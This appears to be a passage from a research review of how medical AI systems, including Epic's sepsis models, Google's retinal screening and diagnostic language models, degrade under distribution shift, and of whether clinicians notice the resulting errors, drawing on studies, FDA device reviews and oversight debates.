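The pandemic caused a problem that staff noticed much sooner. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the sepsis alerts because nurses were reporting too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's:

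| | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients and would by itself have raised the percentage of patients who triggered alerts. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the percentage would have risen only to 14%, and the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 a day. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from a change in the remaining patients, who were sicker on average.

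It is less clear that these alerts were wrong. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call them "spurious" and explain that the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. In the terms used here, this would be a concept shift, since the same fever was now more often caused by a virus. Singh, a co-author, chaired the hospital committee that turned the model off.

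However, the alerts were counted without a matching count of sepsis cases, so they can't show that sepsis became rarer or the model less accurate. COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) found sepsis caused by the virus in 28% of infected patients at five Massachusetts hospitals between 2020 and 2022. In the first months, a third of the patients with this sepsis died, so some of the extra alerts probably identified people in real danger.

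Pausing the alerts could still have been right. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection, which is treated with antibiotics. Antibiotics don't work against a virus, so even a correct alert could prompt the wrong treatment. The number of alerts had also risen by more than 40%, and nurses had little time to check them during an emergency.

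The nurses noticed this shift because it made the model give more alerts. If a change had instead lowered the scores of patients who were developing sepsis, the model would have given fewer alerts and probably nobody would have complained. Michigan also had a committee with the authority to switch the model off. The case therefore provides little evidence about how quickly a hospital without such a committee would react, or how quickly anyone would notice a model that had stopped giving warnings.

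### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it in live use on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems between 2023 and 2025.

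| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic had reported AUCs between 0.83 and 0.86, so this time the company's figures held up in new settings. The old version's AUC at the same four sites was between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version also corrected the old one's most serious fault. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports a similar AUC of 0.86 across 31,951 hospital stays, with about six false alerts for every true one.

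Those results apply to a model that each site had tuned first, and Wong and colleagues had no data on the untuned version. The thresholds also differ so much that one hospital can't safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

The limit in the last row of the table depends on the laboratory. Epic considers the score unreliable in the first hour after a patient arrives unless a blood count is available. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases in time. The same model would be more useful at a hospital whose laboratory returns blood counts faster.

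As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Conditions in a clinic, such as the room and the internet connection, can matter as much as how a system performs in the laboratory. Google developed a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, which can cause blindness if untreated. Thailand has few eye specialists for its millions of people with diabetes. Nurses in local clinics took the photographs and sent them to a specialist, and it could take up to ten weeks to get a reading. Google's system was supposed to give a result within minutes.

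The system's designers had tested it on the right population. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity in a nationwide screening program* (2019) used 25,326 photographs from Thailand's own screening programme. The system found 97% of the patients who needed referral, compared with 74% for the human graders, and its specificity was 96%. But all the photographs were gradable, meaning clear enough to assess.

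Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then observed the system in use at 11 Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images for low quality. Retinal photographs come out best in a dark room, where the pupil opens wide, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken.

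Rejecting a poor image is a form of abstention, and it protects the system's accuracy. But under the study's rules, a patient whose image was rejected had to see a specialist at another hospital, which could mean a long journey and a day without pay. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected photographs they could read themselves, and some discouraged patients from taking part.

The system also had to upload each image for analysis. Where the connection was slow, the queue grew, and one nurse said the clinic had screened only ten people in two hours. A test on stored photographs could not have shown these delays.

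The nurses noticed the problems almost at once, and the designers learned of them because they had sent observers. The designers then changed the rules so that a specialist would review rejected images before anyone sent the patient elsewhere. A later study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022), followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system found 91% of the cases that threatened a patient's sight, and specialists who read the same images found 85%, both with a specificity of 95%. So the system could read Thai retinas accurately in working clinics if it received a usable photograph, and the difficulties in the first clinics came from the conditions in which it was used.

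### When a model changes the data it is judged by

When a sepsis alert leads to treatment that works, a correct model appears to overestimate risk in later records, as happened when the nurses watched high-risk patients more closely. This can also lower the model's AUC.

In a hypothetical hospital, 200 of 1,000 patients show a danger sign. A model alerts staff to all 200, and prompt treatment prevents nine in ten of the crises that would have followed.

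| | Patients | Crises without alerts | Crises with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger sign | 200 | 80 (40%) | 8 (4%) |
| No danger sign | 800 | 40 (5%) | 40 (5%) |

The model predicts 120 crises and prevents 72 of them, so the new records contain only 48. An analyst who compares the predictions with these records also finds that the AUC has fallen from 0.77 to 0.48. Both measures make the model look useless even though it works very well.

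Retraining the model on the new records makes this worse. In those records, patients with the danger sign have slightly fewer crises than the others, so the retrained model learns that the sign is harmless or even protective, as the pneumonia models did with asthma. If the hospital installs it, the alerts for these patients stop, and the hospital finds out only after 80 of the next 200 have had a crisis.

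Researchers have mostly used simulations to study how models degrade in hospital use, because it would be unethical to let a hospital's model degrade on purpose. Bielick and colleagues cite *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023), in which Vaid, Sawant and colleagues used the records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions to simulate hospitals that acted on models predicting death and kidney injury. After one round of retraining, the death model's specificity fell by between 9% and 39% at the same sensitivity. Two models can also interfere with each other. A model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the team built it after the simulated hospital had started using the kidney-injury model.

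In the example above, true cases vanished from the records because treatment had worked. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated the reverse in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*. If clinicians trust a false alarm enough to record the diagnosis, it enters the next training set as a true case, and the retrained model produces more false alarms of the same kind.

Both simulations required assumptions about how often clinicians follow a prediction and what happens when they do. They show that the mechanism can do serious damage, but not how often it does so in real hospitals.

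The harm a model causes can also make it look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem, using radiotherapy for advanced cancer as one example. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but may also gain the most from radiotherapy. A model that correctly predicts short survival for them could lead doctors to withhold the treatment.

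In an example of that case with invented numbers, 40 of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours survive a year with radiotherapy, as do 60 of 100 with slow-growing ones. A model that uses only the tumour's growth rate has an AUC of 0.60. Doctors then stop treating the patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 10 of those 100 survive. The AUC rises to 0.77 because the model's pessimistic predictions come true more often. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would record an improvement, although 30 more people had died.

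Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting with one yes-or-no treatment decision, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has not changed outcomes, so it was of no use for that decision. When a model is supposed to prevent an outcome, stable calibration, which is normally reassuring, can therefore mean that the model isn't preventing it.

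The live test of Epic's second version was subject to another form of feedback. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, making the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the measured accuracy, but they give two reasons to think the effect was small. The rate of sepsis stayed near its historical level at all four sites, and the new alerts replaced older ones without a change in routine.

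A hospital could separate these effects with the kind of trial the Pittsburgh team proposed, in which only some doctors, chosen at random, see the model's output. Such a trial is hard to justify once staff believe the alerts save lives. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Such a comparison is easiest before the first launch.

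### Recalls, incident reports and measured benefits

Most systems in clinical use are never studied as the sepsis model was, so recalls and incident reports are often the only public sign of problems. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. It linked 60 of them to 182 recalls, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

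These recall numbers are a poor guide to distribution shift. A company recalls a product when someone has traced a fault to it, such as a software error that affects every customer. If a device becomes less accurate at one hospital because its patients are now older on average, a recall is unlikely because the device has no such fault. The 890 devices without a recall may have worked well, or nobody may have checked whether they did.

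Incident reports are also hard to interpret. TruDi is a navigation system for sinus surgery, and its maker added AI to it in 2021. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in about three years before the change and at least 100 afterwards. An increase this large is a good reason to investigate, but the reports are unconfirmed, and they don't show how many operations surgeons performed with the system or whether the AI contributed to any injury. The company that now owns TruDi says there is no credible evidence of a link.

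Researchers have measured benefits for patients or clinicians in some recent deployments. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026) reports that the share of stroke patients who received a thrombectomy, the removal of a clot through a blood vessel, doubled at 26 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service that used software for reading brain scans. In the underlying study, the share rose from 2.3% to 4.6%. But it also rose from 1.6% to 2.6% at hospitals without the software, so part of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

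The same report mentions an urgent-care study in which clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study took place at 15 clinics in Nairobi, and the assistant used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not built for Kenyan primary care. The clinics' operator had adapted the assistant to local guidelines and worked with staff to encourage its use. This is good evidence that a model can be useful in a setting it was not designed for, but the result reflects the combined effect of the model, the adaptation and the work with staff, so a clinic that installed only the software might not get the same benefit.

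Hospitals that publish results tend to be unusual. According to the Digital Medicine Society, roughly 60% of clinical AI pilots never lead to lasting use, and the hospitals that consistently succeed have dedicated teams, well-connected data systems and managers who can afford failed pilots. Published failures come from similar hospitals. Michigan had researchers, access to every score and a committee that wanted an answer, so it could show that the sepsis model did poorly. A small hospital with the same model and worse results would probably have published nothing.

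Designers often have no plan to find such failures either. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment. We therefore can't estimate from the known cases what share of systems in use have drifted outside their operating bounds. The known cases do suggest that problems nurses encounter directly come to light soonest. Nurses complained about extra alerts and rejected photographs within weeks or months, whereas a research team showed only after about three years that the sepsis model was missing two-thirds of cases.

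## Experiments on whether clinicians notice a failing system

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that a clinician review a medical AI system's output to catch mistakes before anyone acts on it. This review protects patients from a system used outside its operating bounds only if the clinician can tell that the output is wrong.

### Changes a clinician could watch for

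In their 2021 letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson and colleagues asked whether clinicians are prepared to recognise distribution shift. They offered a checklist of 14 causes but did not test anyone. The causes are grouped into changes in technology, in patients and setting, and in behaviour. The table lists eight of them and what a clinician would probably see of each.

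| Cause | Example from the letter | What a clinician would see |
|---|---|---|
| New measuring device | A more sensitive troponin test changes what a detectable level means | The new test, and more positive results |
| Updated record software | An update changes the definition of a variable | Perhaps odd scores for some patients, but not the new definition |
| Different patients | A city hospital takes over rural practices | Patients unlike those the service usually treats |
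| Different setting | A community hospital adopts a model built at an academic one | Predictions that seem less sensible |
| New treatment | Statins make models of heart disease miscalibrated | The treatment at once, the wrong predictions only over years |
| New payment rules | Sepsis pays better, so doctors record it more often | A change in their own coding |
| New working habits | Staff order tests in a new standard set | The new routine |
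| Reliance on the system | Radiologists who use detection software find fewer cancers | Very little, because their own attention has changed |

A doctor may notice several of these changes without knowing that they affect the model. If no change is visible, the doctor can judge the model only by its output. Finlayson and colleagues therefore also ask clinicians to note when predictions conflict with their own judgement, and hospitals to make such conflicts easy to report. Most experiments have tested whether clinicians notice errors in the output, by giving them wrong answers and counting how many they accept.

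### Diagnoses made wrong on purpose

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They judged the first two cases without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They judged six more with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from models that the team had deliberately biased. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

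Accuracy changed from the 73.0% baseline as follows, in percentage points:

| | No heatmap | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the model's heatmaps revealed this shortcut by highlighting signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered these explanations obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the predictions.

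The heatmaps recovered only about 2.3 of the 11.3 points. The 95% interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have had no effect or may have recovered more than half of the loss. Most of the loss came from participants diagnosing diseases the patients did not have. The participants were fairly young, with a median age of 34, and each saw a biased model only three times.

Radiologists did worse in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, also 2023). The 27 participants graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that guides follow-up. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave participants reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

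| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years of experience, but wrong suggestions still misled them on many images. Their accuracy over the 40 mammograms works out at about 71%, and copying every suggestion would have scored 70%. The inexperienced readers scored about 62%, so they would have done better by copying.

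These percentages don't apply to routine screening. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinicians' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that no real AI made the suggestions, that errors were far more common than in clinical systems, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The review also cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by about the same amount either way, so the problem may lie in how doctors take advice in general.

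Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries of the brain) on 20 scans. When the AI wrongly marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI's false mark. Thirty readings are too few to rule out a moderate effect on very experienced readers, but an effect as large as the one on inexperienced readers is unlikely.

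A model that no longer recognises a disease will often fail to flag it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked readers' eyes. Readers' median sensitivity for cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, and they spent less time looking at those cancers. The study included only ten readers and 60 examinations, but the result matters for distribution shift because readers have nothing to disagree with when the AI doesn't flag a disease.

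### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In it, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This half scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the other half scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the three recommendations without planted errors helped both groups equally, the errors lowered scores by about twice that much on the cases they affected.

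All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The course did not fully protect them from the AI's errors. Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm.

There is some evidence that displayed warnings help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, in which ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations again contained planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

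This remedy may work less well under a real distribution shift. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so there was no particular reason for the three rating models to make the same ones. If a guideline has changed since all the models were trained, they may all rate the outdated advice highly and give it a green light. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure, because the same physicians saw both.

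Citations are another possible safeguard, since a doctor can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with the guidelines, textbooks or case reports it cited. They judged whether each source supported the model's answer and could change their own. The errors in this study were the model's own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with the model. The table covers the decisions in which only the physician or only the model was right at first.

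| | At least one citation seemed to support the model | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Model right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

It was reasonable to rely on the citations. By majority vote of the physicians who rated each question, the model was right on 93% of questions where a source supported its answer and 66% of the others. Citations can still mislead when a source supports a wrong answer, as an outdated protocol in a hospital's files would support outdated advice. But the numbers are small, and physicians who found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably.

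Presenting the output as information instead of advice may also help. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians decided whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental health crisis. Recommendations from a biased model led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the model gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased.

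A remedy that only makes doctors more sceptical has a drawback, because they already reject a good deal of correct advice. In Chanda's study, physicians whose first answer was wrong did not adopt the model's right answer in 61 of 171 decisions. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that physicians trusted a wrong output from a reasoning model in 67 cases and distrusted a right one in 37.

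### Why one clinician can rarely find a limit from cases

Rejecting a wrong answer about one patient is easier than working out that a system has become unreliable. Suppose a model's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%, so that it makes twice as many errors. A doctor learns the true diagnosis for 20 of the patients it assessed. On average there will be two errors among them if nothing has changed and four if accuracy has fallen, but the actual number varies a lot by chance:

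| Errors in 20 cases | Chance at 90% accuracy | Chance at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 68% | 21% |
| 3 | 19% | 21% |
| 4 | 9% | 22% |
| 5 or more | 4% | 37% |

Three errors are almost equally likely whether or not accuracy has fallen, but four are about 2.4 times as likely if it has. After seeing four errors, a doctor who had put the chance of such a fall at 10% should raise it to about 21%. If she reports a problem only at five or more errors, she will rarely raise a false alarm, but she will miss the fall 63% of the time. If she reports at three or more, she will catch it 79% of the time but raise a false alarm in about a third of the periods when nothing has changed. To catch it 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate, she would need nearly 80 confirmed cases, which would take a year and a half at one a week.

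She would then know that accuracy had fallen, but not for whom. Suppose a fifth of patients take a certain drug, and the model is now right for only 40% of them but still right for 90% of the others. Overall accuracy is again 80%. Among her 20 cases, about four patients take the drug, and the model is wrong about two or three of them. If she thinks to group patients by that drug, this looks like a pattern. But even if the model were still right for 90% of all patients, any given group of four would have a 5% chance of containing two or more errors. If she checks ten unrelated characteristics, such as age, sex and ward, the chance that at least one group looks this bad is roughly 40%.

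In practice, doctors usually get worse feedback than in this example. A doctor may learn the diagnosis only for patients the model flagged, because only they have a biopsy, while a patient it missed may be diagnosed later at another hospital.

People can also miss a system's limits when the evidence is visible to them. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants used a rule they had just learned to classify simulated tissue samples by their proportions of dark and light cells. A fictitious AI gave the right answer for 50 of 60 samples but the wrong one for all ten with 40% dark cells. Each time, participants could see on the screen that the AI's answer contradicted the rule, yet, as the title indicates, they adopted its errors.

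A hospital can detect a drop in accuracy much more reliably by pooling doctors' reports. If 20 doctors each contribute 20 confirmed cases, the expected number of errors is 40 at 90% accuracy and 80 at 80%. Chance would usually change these totals by no more than about 12 and 16, so the hospital could easily tell the two accuracy levels apart. The doctors would have to record the cases the model got right as well as those it got wrong.

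### The dispute over clinician oversight

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), a *BMJ* article, argues that relying on clinicians to check AI shifts responsibility for its safety from developers to doctors. In its example, an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If the doctor accepts the output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to write a justification, reassure the patient and accept the blame if the tool is right. The article calls it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably detect errors in complex systems.

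*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026), a *Lancet* viewpoint, similarly describes such oversight as mostly "symbolic reassurance". The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports the legal scholar Nicholson Price's warning that rushed care leaves little time for careful checking, especially where money is short. Price suggests giving clinicians limited, clearly defined checking duties for now, with training and support. In the longer term, he wants regulators to evaluate systems as independent tools that can work safely without constant supervision.

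The main argument for keeping the clinician's check is that clinicians have local knowledge. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) explains that regulators leave much of the governance to the clinician, who presumably knows the patient and the hospital. This knowledge can be more useful than counting errors, because a doctor who knows that the laboratory changed its troponin test last week has a reason to doubt the model before it makes a mistake. In the thyroid example, the endocrinologist has examined the patient and may have seen something the tool did not.

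Some experiments also show clinicians correcting a model. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists worked with a language model called AMIE. They reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented details, in 6.5% of its responses. The researchers found that the cardiologists identified most of the hallucinations, and that the cardiologists and model together made fewer errors overall. This is good evidence about errors that contradict the patient's file, such as a scan finding that isn't in the scan report, which a cardiologist can check in a minute. It is weaker evidence about errors that the file doesn't contradict, such as a risk estimate twice as high as it should be.

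*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial with 5,264 AI-assisted observations by pathologists. The model was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%), and 12 (0.2% of the total) met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Harm was rare partly because the model was rarely wrong. If a distribution shift raised its error rate to 20% and the same share of errors led to harm, the harm rate would rise to about 2%. The trial can't show whether pathologists would become more suspicious as errors became more frequent.

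The largest trials of clinicians working with AI also had favourable results. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 participants, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. But a trial in which AI works well doesn't test whether clinicians would notice if it stopped working.

The critics are right about the fault that matters most here, a gradual loss of accuracy in some group of patients, because even a doctor who reviews each case carefully doesn't have enough data to detect it. Their argument is weaker for errors a doctor can check against the patient or the file, and for changes the doctor knows about directly. Even these checks need the right conditions. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs,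 authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. Participants in the experiments with planted errors mostly had the time and the authority, but they still accepted many wrong answers.

### What short experiments leave out

In most of these experiments, clinicians spent about an hour using a system that was wrong in a third to a half of the cases that mattered. A clinician on a ward may use one for months and see few errors. According to a brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), people may become less vigilant when a system is highly reliable, and so miss its few errors. An experiment with frequent errors can't measure this loss of vigilance, and may make clinicians look more alert than they would be at work.

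People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists reread screening examinations from a set containing far more cancers than usual. Even without AI, they caught a larger share of the cancers than the original screening readers had, and wrongly flagged more healthy women.

Other differences could make clinicians on a ward better at catching errors than the experiments suggest. They can repeat a test, ask a colleague or wait to see how a patient responds. Participants reading a written case usually can't do any of these, and they don't find out afterwards which of the system's answers were wrong, so they can't learn its weak points. Michigan's nurses, by contrast, had weeks to notice that the sepsis alerts had increased.

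Long use of AI may also weaken the skill that clinicians need to check it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so a change in patients could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, doctors who have used a system for months could be less able to notice its failures than the newcomers in most of these experiments.

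## Surveys of what product documents disclose and what hospitals check

A doctor who doubts a system's output can ask where its designers tested it. If the product's documents don't include this information, the hospital can test the system on its own patients. Researchers have counted how often the documents include it and how often hospitals run such tests.

### Public summaries of authorised devices

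When the FDA authorises a medical device, it publishes a summary of the evidence. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the summaries of all 691 AI devices that the agency had listed by July 2023. In the table below, prospective data are those a team plans to collect and then gathers as patients arrive, and retrospective data come from existing records.

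| Information in the public summary | Share of devices |
|---|---|
| Study design | 53.3% |
| Number of patients or cases tested | 46.7% |
| Whether the data were retrospective or prospective | 44.1% |
| Sensitivity | 24.0% |
| Number of test sites | 18.4% |
| Results for separate groups, such as men and women | 8.7% |
| Some prospective data | 7.7% |
| Patient demographics | 4.5% |

The last figure seems to count only summaries that gave patients' race or ethnicity, because more devices than that had separate results for men and women. A hospital could compare the ethnic mix of the test patients with that of its own patients for about one device in 22.

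The tests were often small. Where summaries gave the numbers, the medians were 300 participants and four sites. A test of that size has about 75 participants per site, or 15 cases if a fifth of them have the disease. Even if the device found all 15 cases at one site, it could still miss up to 18% of cases there, by the calculation used earlier for tests with no failures.

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found similar gaps among the 903 devices listed by August 2024. Companies reported a clinical performance study for 56% of the devices and said they had done none for 24%. For the remaining 20%, it was unclear from the documents whether a study had been done. Only 53 devices, or 6%, had a clearly prospective study.

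Part of the explanation is that about 97% of the devices went through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This doesn't always require a new clinical study. Lin and colleagues cite a finding that a third of the AI devices cleared this way trace their equivalence back to products without AI. Equivalence to such a product is weak evidence about which patients a new model will make errors on.

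Disclosure has improved in some respects. The share of devices with separate results for patient groups rose from 2.5% of those cleared before 2021 to 19.3% of later ones. But the share with a reported safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%.

A company may have run a test that its public summary leaves out. It may have given the results to the FDA or published them elsewhere. In Lin's review, 39% of the devices had at least one related journal article. The reviews therefore measure only what a hospital can find in the public summaries.

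Lin and colleagues also print extracts from the summaries, including one about THINQ, a program from the company CorticoMetrics. According to the extract, the company tested accuracy by comparing the program's results with brain images that experts had labelled, and tested whether repeated scans gave the same results. The extract has no information on the patients' ages, the scanners used or whether any patients had tumours, and no warning about untested conditions. Other parts of the summary may cover some of these points. If they don't, a hospital cannot tell whether the program was validated on patients and scanners like its own.

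### Missing validation and recalls

If companies that skip validation sell less reliable products, those products should have more recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 devices. Those with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

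*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed the 903 devices from Windecker's review and found a weaker link between clinical studies and recalls. Companies recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but most of this difference disappeared after adjustment. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

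Hardware may explain part of the original difference. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device and 2.1% of software-only products. A physical device can fail in more ways, and Lin's review includes one recall for low battery life and another for a probe handle that could crack. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware.

But Ren's estimate may be too low because the team also adjusted for problems reported after the products went on sale. If weak validation causes such problems, adjusting for them removes some of its effect from the estimate. Both studies also had too few recalled devices, 43 in one and 60 in the other, to settle how much validation matters, and recalls are a poor measure of distribution shift.

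### What a hospital can learn from a model card

Many predictive models reach hospitals inside electronic record software, and some are not regulated as medical devices. Since January 2025, US rules have required the makers of certified record software to describe the models they supply in what officials call a model card. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the card includes the model's output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Users must be able to access a plain-language version from the software.

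The table fills in some of these fields with the figures Epic reported for its first sepsis model. It is an illustration, not Epic's own document.

| Field | Entry | What a hospital still could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Score from 0 to 100, meant as the percentage chance of sepsis within six hours | How many of its own alerts would be correct |
| Development data | 405,000 patient encounters | Whether those patients were as ill as its own |
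| Performance | AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 | Whether scores rise before doctors suspect sepsis |

A better card would fill some of these gaps. If Epic had stated that it counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, a careful reader could have suspected that some of the high scores came too late to be useful.

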